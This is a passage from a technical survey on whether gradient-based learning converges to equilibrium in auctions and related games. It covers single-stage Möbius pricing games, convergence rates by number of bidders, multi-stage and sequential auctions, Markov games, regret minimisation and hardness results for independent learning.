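With three or more bidders, the error falls only as a power of time, because bidders with low values almost never win and so learn very little. For $n$ bidders with uniform values, the shrinking term in the error equation becomes $-(n-1)v^{n-2}y/s$, which near equilibrium reduces the error at a relative rate of $n\,v^{n-2}$. With ten bidders, that rate is 10 at a value of 1 but one ten-millionth at a value of 0.1.

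Both the current bid and the equilibrium bid lie between 0 and $v$, so an error of size $E$ can occur only at values of at least $E$. With uniform values, the relative rate at those values is at least about $E^{n-2}$, so $E$ falls at a rate of at least about $E^{n-1}$. Solving this inequality for $E$ gives the exponent in the bound.

| Bidders (uniform values) | Bound on the largest error | Time until the bound reaches 0.01 |
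|---|---|---|
| 2 | $e^{-t}$ | 4.6 |
| 3 | $1/(1+t)$ | 99 |
| 4 | $(1+2t)^{-1/2}$ | 5,000 |
| 5 | $(1+3t)^{-1/3}$ | 333,000 |

Bichler and colleagues prove that no better exponent is possible, because learning converges this slowly from some starting points. The constants are much less certain. For three bidders, they give a starting point from which the error stays above about $0.014/t$, far below the upper bound of $1/(1+t)$.

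Slow convergence of the bids matters less for payoffs, as in the ten-bidder experiment of Heidekrüger and colleagues. The theorem's payoff bound is cruder, guaranteeing only that no bidder, whatever their value, can gain more than $2(1+nf_+^2/f_-)E(t)$ by deviating. For two bidders with uniform values, this bound is six times the largest error, so an error of 0.01 limits the gain to 0.06. The loss against an equilibrium opponent is far smaller, but the guarantee must also cover opponents whose bids deviate from equilibrium.

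### Which games the theorem covers

The same argument works whenever the gradient has the right form. For games in which high bids win, it is

$$B(v)\,\frac{m(v)-\alpha(v)}{\alpha'(v)}-A(v),$$

where $m(v)$ is the break-even bid, at which a bidder with value $v$ wouldn't care about winning. Bichler and colleagues call these games Möbius pricing games. As a function of the slope $\alpha'$, the gradient is a ratio of two linear expressions, which mathematicians call a Möbius transformation.

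Two properties decide whether a game belongs to the class.

1. If we hold fixed who wins, a slightly higher bid changes the bidder's expected payoff by an amount that depends on their value but not on the bid. In a first-price auction, it costs the probability of winning.
2. The payoff difference between just winning and just losing is a straight-line function of the bid. In a first-price auction it is $v-b$.

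Pay-as-bid auctions of several identical units have both properties if each bidder wants one unit. So do auctions for ranked advertising slots in which each advertiser submits one bid and pays it for every click. Price competition has them if customers buy a fixed quantity from the cheapest firm, with costs in place of values. The class also includes versions with platform fees or an uncertain number of rivals, and some with interdependent or affiliated costs.

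The general theorem assumes that $A$, $B$ and $m$ are continuous, that $A$ and $B$ are positive except at the least competitive type (the lowest value or the highest cost), and that $m$ never decreases. Learning then converges to the only bid function at which the gradient is zero. In games where the payoff is a profit margin times a probability of winning, that function is an equilibrium, though with interdependent or affiliated costs this requires further conditions.

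Learning can converge to a strategy that isn't an equilibrium, because a gradient measures only the effect of small changes. Bichler and colleagues construct a game for two firms with uniform costs, whose profits include an extra term scaled by $\theta$. The term depends on the rival's cost and averages to zero over the rivals a firm beats at its current price. The gradient therefore doesn't depend on $\theta$, and learning always leads to the price $(1+c)/2$ for a firm with cost $c$. This is an equilibrium only if $\theta$ is at most $27/16$. At $\theta=2$, a firm with zero cost earns 0.5 at its learned price of $\tfrac12$ but could earn 0.51 by charging $\tfrac23$. The game is artificial, but it shows that convergence and equilibrium need separate proofs.

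Risk aversion falls outside the class because it replaces $v-b$ with a curved utility, so the line in the second property is no longer straight. Elastic demand, where customers buy less at higher prices, has the same effect, since the profit from winning is then the margin times a quantity that depends on the price. In an all-pay contest, the difference between winning and losing is the whole prize whatever the bid, so there is no break-even bid. Learning may still succeed in these games. The experiments with risk-averse players and with all-pay first rounds mostly ended near equilibrium, but this theorem doesn't explain why.

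### Elastic demand

In *Stability Beyond Minty*, Höhener and Bichler (2026) proved that the Minty condition also fails for price competition with elastic demand, even arbitrarily close to equilibrium. They then restricted the shared pricing function to between two and four straight pieces, so that learning changes only a few slopes, and searched by computer for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls along every learning path.

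The search is for a polynomial whose rate of decrease can be written as a sum of squares. Such a sum can't be negative, so the polynomial can't rise anywhere. The solver returned a candidate for all 243 combinations of market, number of pieces and learning rule, though in six cases the rate of decrease rounded to zero. Höhener and Bichler had verified that the Minty condition fails in 111 of the combinations.

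For ordinary gradient steps, every candidate was quadratic, so a suitably weighted squared distance can fall throughout even where the plain squared distance sometimes rises. Because the results are numerical, each needs a separate check for rounding errors. They also hold only for a fixed number of pieces, and convergence for every such number wouldn't by itself prove it for unrestricted pricing functions.

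### Grids and noisy gradients

A computer can't update infinitely many values in continuous time, so Bichler and colleagues also analyse an algorithm that stores bids for a finite list of values. It estimates the slope from the difference between neighbouring bids and sets a minimum for that difference, which keeps the gradient finite where bids bunch together. After each step, it moves any bid outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted bid. If the steps are small enough, each update preserves the order of two bid functions, and the trapping argument still works.

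For two bidders with uniform values, about 9,100 rounds are enough to bring every stored bid within 0.01 of equilibrium. For three bidders, the guarantee requires 1.5 billion rounds. Pieroth and colleagues trained for only 10,000 iterations, including in auctions with five bidders, and ended with small average errors. The guarantee is much more pessimistic than their results because it must cover the worst starting point and the slowest bidder.

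Errors in the gradient also do more harm when there are more bidders. If every gradient is off by up to 0.01, the bids of two uniform bidders still end within about 0.01 of equilibrium, plus a term for the grid. The corresponding bound is 0.14 for three bidders and 0.38 for five. Both are very loose, since bids lie between 0 and 1.

The outcome is better when the errors are random and average to zero. On a fixed grid, with step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate, the bids converge with probability 1 to the grid's resting point. That point approaches the true equilibrium as the grid becomes finer and the floor is lowered. If the steps are constant, the program can instead reduce the error by averaging many samples. When the noise has a standard deviation of 1, keeping the error below 0.01 for 300 values over 10,000 rounds with 99 per cent confidence takes about 400,000 samples for each value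 in each round.

These guarantees assume that the program adjusts the bid at each value separately. In a neural network, changing a weight to improve the bid at one value also changes the bids at others, so two ordered bid functions may not stay ordered. Bichler and colleagues state that extending the result to networks would require a separate argument. The theorem also doesn't apply to games with more than one stage.

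### Players who learn separately

Requiring bidders to share a strategy still allows every equilibrium of a symmetric first-price auction, because the only equilibrium is symmetric, but it rules out many learning paths. Bidders with identical payoffs will follow different paths if they start from different bid functions, use different learning rates or estimate their gradients from different samples.

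Suppose bidder 1 bids $0.6v$ and bidder 2 bids $0.5v$. At a value of 0.8, bidder 1's gradient is $-0.32$. Above a value of $\tfrac56$, bidder 1 is certain to win, so raising the bid only increases what it pays, and the gradient is $-1$. The first step therefore lowers bidder 1's bids more above $\tfrac56$ than below it, and its bids are no longer a linear function of its value.

In this case, bidder 1's bid still moves in the right direction, but its speed now depends on the slope of bidder 2's bid function at the value where bidder 2 would make the same bid. Two possible bid functions for bidder 1 can touch and still move at different speeds if they face different rivals, so the trapping argument fails. The main question Bichler and colleagues leave open is whether the symmetric path is stable when players learn independently. Höhener and Bichler also exclude independent learners from their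 results.

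## What changes when the game has several stages

The convergence proof for symmetric self-play covers a single decision. Each player has one private number and makes one bid, and all players use the same bid function, so learning adjusts only that function. In the sequential auction with three bidders and two objects, the second bid can also depend on the announced price. Learning then adjusts two bidding rules at once, and the best version of each depends on the other.

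### Working backwards

One might try to extend the proof by working backwards from the last stage. That stage is a one-shot auction, so it should settle by the single-stage theorem. Bidders would then know what to expect after losing the first sale, so the first stage would also be a one-shot auction and the theorem would apply again.

In the textbook case this is almost right. Suppose the three bidders have uniform values, all bid $\alpha(v)$ in the first sale and $\gamma(v)$ in the second whatever the price, and both functions are increasing. As in the derivation of the equilibrium bids, a bidder who narrowly loses the first sale goes on to win the second, so winning the first object is worth only $\gamma(v)$. The first-stage gradient is

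$$2v\,\frac{\gamma(v)-\alpha(v)}{\alpha'(v)}-v^2 .$$

This has the form of a Möbius pricing game whose break-even bid is $\gamma(v)$. If the second bids stood still, the theorem of Bichler and colleagues would cover the first stage. The second-stage gradient is

$$2(1-v)\left[\frac{v-\gamma(v)}{\gamma'(v)}-v\right].$$

The bracket is the gradient of the ordinary two-bidder auction and does not depend on the first bids. So the second bids move toward $v/2$ regardless of the first bids, and the first bids adjust to them. If $\gamma(v)=cv$, the first bids are stationary at $\tfrac{2c}{3}v$, so their target moves from $0.4v$ to $v/3$ as $c$ falls from 0.6 to 0.5.

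Even here the theorem doesn't quite apply, because it allows the gradient to vanish only for the lowest value. The factor $2(1-v)$ makes the gradient vanish at the highest value, because strong bidders rarely reach the second sale. A bidder with value 0.99 gets there about 2 per cent of the time, and one with value 1 never does.

### Where the argument breaks

The networks in the experiments also take the price as an input. To work out how much losing the first sale lowers their payoff, a bidder needs the second bid they would make after a narrow loss, when the price is barely above their own first bid and so is the lowest they can see after losing. Suppose first bids start at $v/2$ and fall towards $v/3$. A bidder with value 0.6 initially loses only at prices above 0.3. As bids fall, prices between 0.2 and 0.3 appear, and no simulated game has yet trained this bidder's second bid at those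 prices. So while bids are falling, the first-stage gradient depends on the least-trained second bids.

A learner that stored a separate bid for each price would have arbitrary bids for prices it never saw in training. A neural network extrapolates from nearby prices, and the random bids that REINFORCE and PPO draw produce some unusually low prices during training. Both probably help in the experiments, but a proof would have to bound the extrapolation error.

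Separate learners cause a different problem, because the last stage has no fixed equilibrium to settle at while the first bids are still changing. Suppose bidder 1 bids $0.3v$ in the first sale, bidders 2 and 3 bid $0.4v$, and the seller announces that bidder 3 won at a price of 0.24. Bidder 1's value must then be below 0.8 and bidder 2's below 0.6. The second sale is an asymmetric auction, one of the few with a formula, and both bidders' highest equilibrium bid is $\frac{0.8\times0.6}{0.8+0.6}\approx0.343$. Bidder 2 with a value just under 0.6 should bid about 0.34 instead of $v/2\approx0.30$, and bidder 1 with a value just under 0.8 should bid about 0.34 instead of $v/2\approx0.40$. If bidder 1 later moves to $0.4v$ in the first sale as well, the equilibrium second bids go back to $v/2$.

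If the object has a common value, the best second bid after a given first-stage price depends on the first-stage strategy, even when all bidders share it. In the mineral rights model, each observation is at most twice the common value. Suppose the first stage uses first-price rules and the price is 0.2. If bidders bid half their observation, the winner observed 0.4, so the object is worth at least 0.2. If they bid a third, the winner observed 0.6, so the object is worth at least 0.3.

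Other games in the experiments differ in the same way. If the organiser of the elimination contest publishes the finalists' values, they know each other's values in the final, whatever happened in the first round. If the organiser publishes the bids, each finalist has to infer the other's value from a bid, and the first-round strategy behind that bid may still be changing. In price competition with private costs, the follower's best reply to a given price doesn't depend on how the leader chose it, but the follower practises only on prices the leader posts.

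### Games in which everyone sees the state

Beliefs stop mattering if the whole state of play is public, as in the Markov games that most multi-stage theorems cover. The last stage is then the same game however the players reached it. Working backwards from the last stage can still fail, because the players' actions determine which state comes next.

Suppose two players each show heads or tails in the first stage and earn nothing. In the second stage, player 1 gets 1 from player 2 if the coins matched, and player 2 gets 1 from player 1 if they didn't. On its own, the first stage pays the same whatever the players do, and the second stage gives them no choices. But the two stages together are matching pennies, where gradient steps cycle.

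Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, prove this in general. In a potential game, such as a congestion game, a single function $\Phi$ tracks the gain to any player who alone changes strategy. A game with several states may have no potential as a whole, even if every state is a potential game. It does have one if, for example, the players' actions can't affect which state comes next, but in an elimination contest they do.

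Independent learning works well when the whole game has a potential $\Phi$. If each player follows their own gradient, they climb $\Phi$ together, and every point where the climb stops is an equilibrium. Leonardos and colleagues prove that the players reach an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium after on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ steps with exact gradients and $1/\varepsilon^6$ with sampled ones. For $\varepsilon=0.01$, that is $10^4$ and $10^{12}$ steps, ignoring constants.

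First-price auctions don't have such a potential, because it would require the two bidders' bids to affect each other's gradients equally. Suppose bidders learn only a slope, and their slopes are 0.5 and 0.6. The lower bidder's gradient is zero whatever the rival's slope is, while the higher bidder's gradient changes at a rate of about 1.08 as the lower bidder's slope rises.

### Two players with opposed interests

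A stage-by-stage argument does work for two-player zero-sum games if it is about regret. Poker programs use counterfactual regret minimisation, which runs a separate no-regret rule at every decision point. Each rule weights its results by the probability that the opponent's choices and the cards lead to that point, so a player also learns about points that their own strategy avoids. A player's regret in the whole game is at most the sum of the positive regrets at these points. Suitably weighted average strategies therefore approach a Nash equilibrium, by the same calculation as in one-shot games.

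The method handles private cards, but it needs a finite tree, and it learns nothing about points in the game that the opponent never allows it to reach. *Extensive-form perfect equilibrium* addresses the second problem by requiring strategies that remain good when every player occasionally makes mistakes. *Last-Iterate Convergence in Adaptive Regret Minimization for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium* (2025) is about reaching an approximate version of this equilibrium with the current strategies instead of their average.

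When the state is public and the game has $S$ states, $H$ stages, and $A$ and $B$ actions for the two players, Bai and colleagues' better self-play algorithm finds an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium after about $H^6S(A+B)/\varepsilon^2$ games, up to logarithmic factors. Any method needs at least about $H^3S(A+B)/\varepsilon^2$ games.

Learning a best response to a fixed opponent can be harder than finding an equilibrium. If the opponent's strategy can depend on the whole history of play, the task is as hard as learning parity with noise, which means recovering a hidden pattern of bits from unreliable answers. Computer scientists believe that no fast algorithm exists for this problem. If they are right, no efficient learner can guarantee low regret against every possible opponent in these games, so any guarantee has to use the fact that the opponent is learning too.

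### Starting close to an equilibrium

Some theorems drop the restriction on payoffs and instead assume that learning starts near an equilibrium. *On the convergence of policy gradient methods to Nash equilibria* (Giannou, Lotidis and colleagues, 2022) studies games with finitely many states and actions and any number of players. In the paper, an equilibrium is stable if the gradient at every nearby strategy points towards it. This is the Minty condition with a strict inequality, required only locally. If players start close enough to a stable equilibrium and take small enough steps, they converge to it with a probability as close to 1 as desired.

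One of the learning rules is a version of REINFORCE. Under a somewhat stronger condition, the distance of the players' strategies from equilibrium shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$ over $n$ games, so reaching a distance of 0.01 takes on the order of $10^8$ games. If the equilibrium is strict, meaning every player would do worse by choosing any other action in any state, then with a modified projection step the players reach it exactly after finitely many games.

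Giannou and colleagues explain that such results have to be local because a game can have several equilibria or cycles, and because an unlucky run of sampled gradients can always push the players out of the region from which they would have converged.

These theorems don't apply to the auctions. They assume that all players see the same state and that every state occurs under every strategy, but in an auction a price never occurs if nobody bids it. The stability condition also fails for continuous bid functions, because the Minty condition fails arbitrarily close to the first-price equilibrium. Restricting bids to a grid can make the equilibrium strict, but only by a narrow margin. With bids 0.01 apart in the two-bidder auction, the next-best bid earns only 0.0002 less than the best one. The bound on the time to reach a strict equilibrium grows faster than the inverse square of that margin,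 and the inverse square alone is 25 million here.

### A simple continuous game where gradients fail

Linear-quadratic games are in some ways simpler than auctions. A state, such as the position of a vehicle, responds linearly to the players' actions, and each player tries to minimize a quadratic function of the state and the actions. A strategy is a short list of numbers by which the player multiplies the state. *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games* (Mazumdar, 2019) shows that every point where all the players' gradients are zero is a Nash equilibrium, but that policy gradient can fail to converge to one even when it starts nearby.

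Learners can move away from an equilibrium even when they start close to it. Suppose player 1 chooses $x$ and earns $2xy-\tfrac12x^2$, while player 2 chooses $y$ and earns $2xy-\tfrac12y^2$. If either player stays at 0, the other's best choice is 0, so $x=y=0$ is an equilibrium, and it is the only one. But if the players start at $x=y=0.1$ and follow their gradients, $2y-x$ and $2x-y$, both numbers increase and keep moving away from 0. Each player's payoff is concave in their own number, but the interaction between the numbers is stronger than that curvature.

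Mazumdar generated many linear-quadratic games in which the players avoid the equilibria. In simulations, the players ended in cycles whose time average was not an equilibrium. So continuous actions and few parameters don't guarantee convergence. This is weaker evidence about auctions, because these games have no private information and no last round. Zero-sum payoffs again make a difference. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient for Sequential Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2019) shows that a leader-follower version of policy gradient converges to the equilibrium from any permitted start.

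### Independent learning in Markov games

Complexity theory directly limits learning in Markov games, which have several stages. In a one-shot game, all players can have low regret by each running multiplicative weights. But in *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games*, Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023) prove that, unless P = PPAD, no polynomial-time algorithm can find a sequence of strategies that gives both players low regret in every two-player Markov game. This result covers strategies that depend only on the current state. For three players, and under a slightly stronger assumption, it extends to strategies that use the whole history.

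A central program that knows the game and chooses everyone's strategies can't do it either if the players randomise separately, so the obstacle isn't a lack of information about the other players.

Foster and colleagues measure regret against all strategies, including those that react to the history, and use a two-stage game to show why this matters. Player 2 picks 1 or 2 at random in the first stage and repeats the choice in the second. Player 1 earns $\tfrac12$ in the first stage if player 2 picked 1, and another $\tfrac12$ in the second for matching player 2. On average, any strategy that ignores the history earns $\tfrac12$, while one that uses the first payoff to work out player 2's choice earns $\tfrac34$. Bidders who react to an announced price use history in the same way. All players can have low regret if it is measured only against strategies that ignore the history, and Foster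 and colleagues cite an algorithm by Erez and co-authors that achieves this.

The proof repeats a one-shot game with $m$ actions for about $m$ stages. Suppose the players have low regret over a list of $T$ strategy pairs. A deviator who doesn't know which pair is in use can infer it from the first few stages and play a best reply for the rest. Because regret is low, this deviation gains little, so some pair on the list must be close to a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game in some stage. Searching the list would then solve the PPAD-hard problem of finding such a near-equilibrium.

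This argument needs long games, because the number of stages needed to tell $T$ pairs apart grows with $\log T$. The three-player theorem requires $T$ to be below $e^{\varepsilon^2n/16}$, where the game has about $n/2$ stages. With three stages, $n$ is about 6 and the limit is below 2 for any $\varepsilon$ up to 1, so the theorem doesn't rule out anything.

The same obstacle probably does not arise with so few stages. Foster and colleagues describe an algorithm, DORIS, whose regret depends on the logarithm of the number of strategies. For strategies that use the history, that logarithm grows at least like $(SA)^{H-1}$. With 64 states and 64 actions, this expression equals 4,096 for two stages and almost 17 million for three. The logarithm is large, but it stays polynomial in the number of states and actions when the number of stages is fixed. However, DORIS needs far too much computation,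 and its players must see each other's strategies after every game. Even with so few stages, low regret would lead only to coarse correlated equilibria.

### Auctions that repeat

*Impossibility of No-Regret in Multi-Agent Bidding* (Yang, Kumar and Kroer, October 2026) studies $T$ second-price auctions in a row, as in internet advertising. Each bidder has a budget or a target return on spending, and bids their value times a multiplier that they adjust over time. This is less like a sequential auction than it sounds, because nature draws new values in every round, nobody drops out after winning, and a price gives no information about a rival's next value. Only what each bidder has spent and won so far, and what the bidding programs have learned, carry over between rounds.

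If a bidder's payoff responds smoothly to spending, the bidder's regret is at least proportional to how much their multiplier varies over time. If all bidders had low regret and kept to their budgets, their multipliers would therefore be nearly constant and would give a pacing equilibrium, which is PPAD-hard to compute. So unless randomised algorithms can solve PPAD problems quickly, no fast method can give every bidder low regret while respecting the constraints in all such markets. This hardness result concerns markets with many bidders and a number of rounds polynomial in that number, so it implies nothing about a market with three bidders and two objects.

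Their simulations are better evidence that learning can fail to converge in small games. Three bidders compete for three kinds of item, each worth about $\tfrac23$ to one bidder, $\tfrac13$ to another and nothing to the third. When bidder 1 bids more, bidder 2 pays more and so bids less. Bidder 3 then pays less and bids more, so bidder 1 pays more and bids less. The multipliers keep cycling under several widely used rules, and every bidder's regret grows in proportion to time.

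Budgets don't always cause cycles. *Robust Temporal Guarantees in Budgeted Sequential Auctions* (2026) studies a simple update rule with step size $\eta$ and proves that all bids settle within order $\eta$ of a common level. This takes at most about $\frac{11}{\eta\rho}\ln\frac1\eta$ rounds, where $\rho$ is the smallest budget per round, or about 15,000 rounds for $\eta=0.01$ and $\rho=\tfrac13$.

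*Reimbursement as a Revenue Instrument in Costly Clock Auctions* (2026) is closer to the games here because its bidders hold private signals and repeatedly decide whether to stay in. It trains bidders by regret minimisation and notes that this method is not generally guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium in such auctions. All 150 learned sets of strategies had a small utility loss, but nine differed noticeably from the equilibrium that theory predicts. The paper also warns that, as with the verifier's estimates, a small average loss can hide larger errors at rare histories.

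### The uncovered combination

The table sets the positive results side by side.

| Result | Stages | Private information | Actions | Payoffs | What converges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bichler and colleagues | one | continuous | continuous | symmetric, one shared strategy | current strategy |
| Counterfactual regret minimisation | several | finite | finite | two-player zero-sum | average strategies |
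| Bai and colleagues | several | none | finite | two-player zero-sum | strategies built from stored copies |
| Leonardos and colleagues | unlimited | none | finite | common potential | best strategies along the way |
| Giannou and colleagues | unlimited | none | finite | any | current strategies, from a nearby start |
| Zero-sum linear-quadratic games | unlimited | none | continuous | two-player zero-sum | current strategies |

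None of these results covers games in which a player keeps a private value, drawn from a continuous range, across stages. All the sequential auctions and elimination contests in Pieroth and colleagues' experiments are such games, and so is price competition if the leader's cost helps the follower estimate its own cost. The experiments also include players who drop out, prices or bids that reveal information, risk aversion, first rounds in which losers pay, and separate neural networks. Each of these falls outside the single-stage theorem too, or has no meaning in a single-stage game.

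The symmetric first-price auction with private values seems the easiest place to start, because its second-round bids move toward equilibrium on their own. Contests with published bids seem much harder, because first-round bids are also signals.
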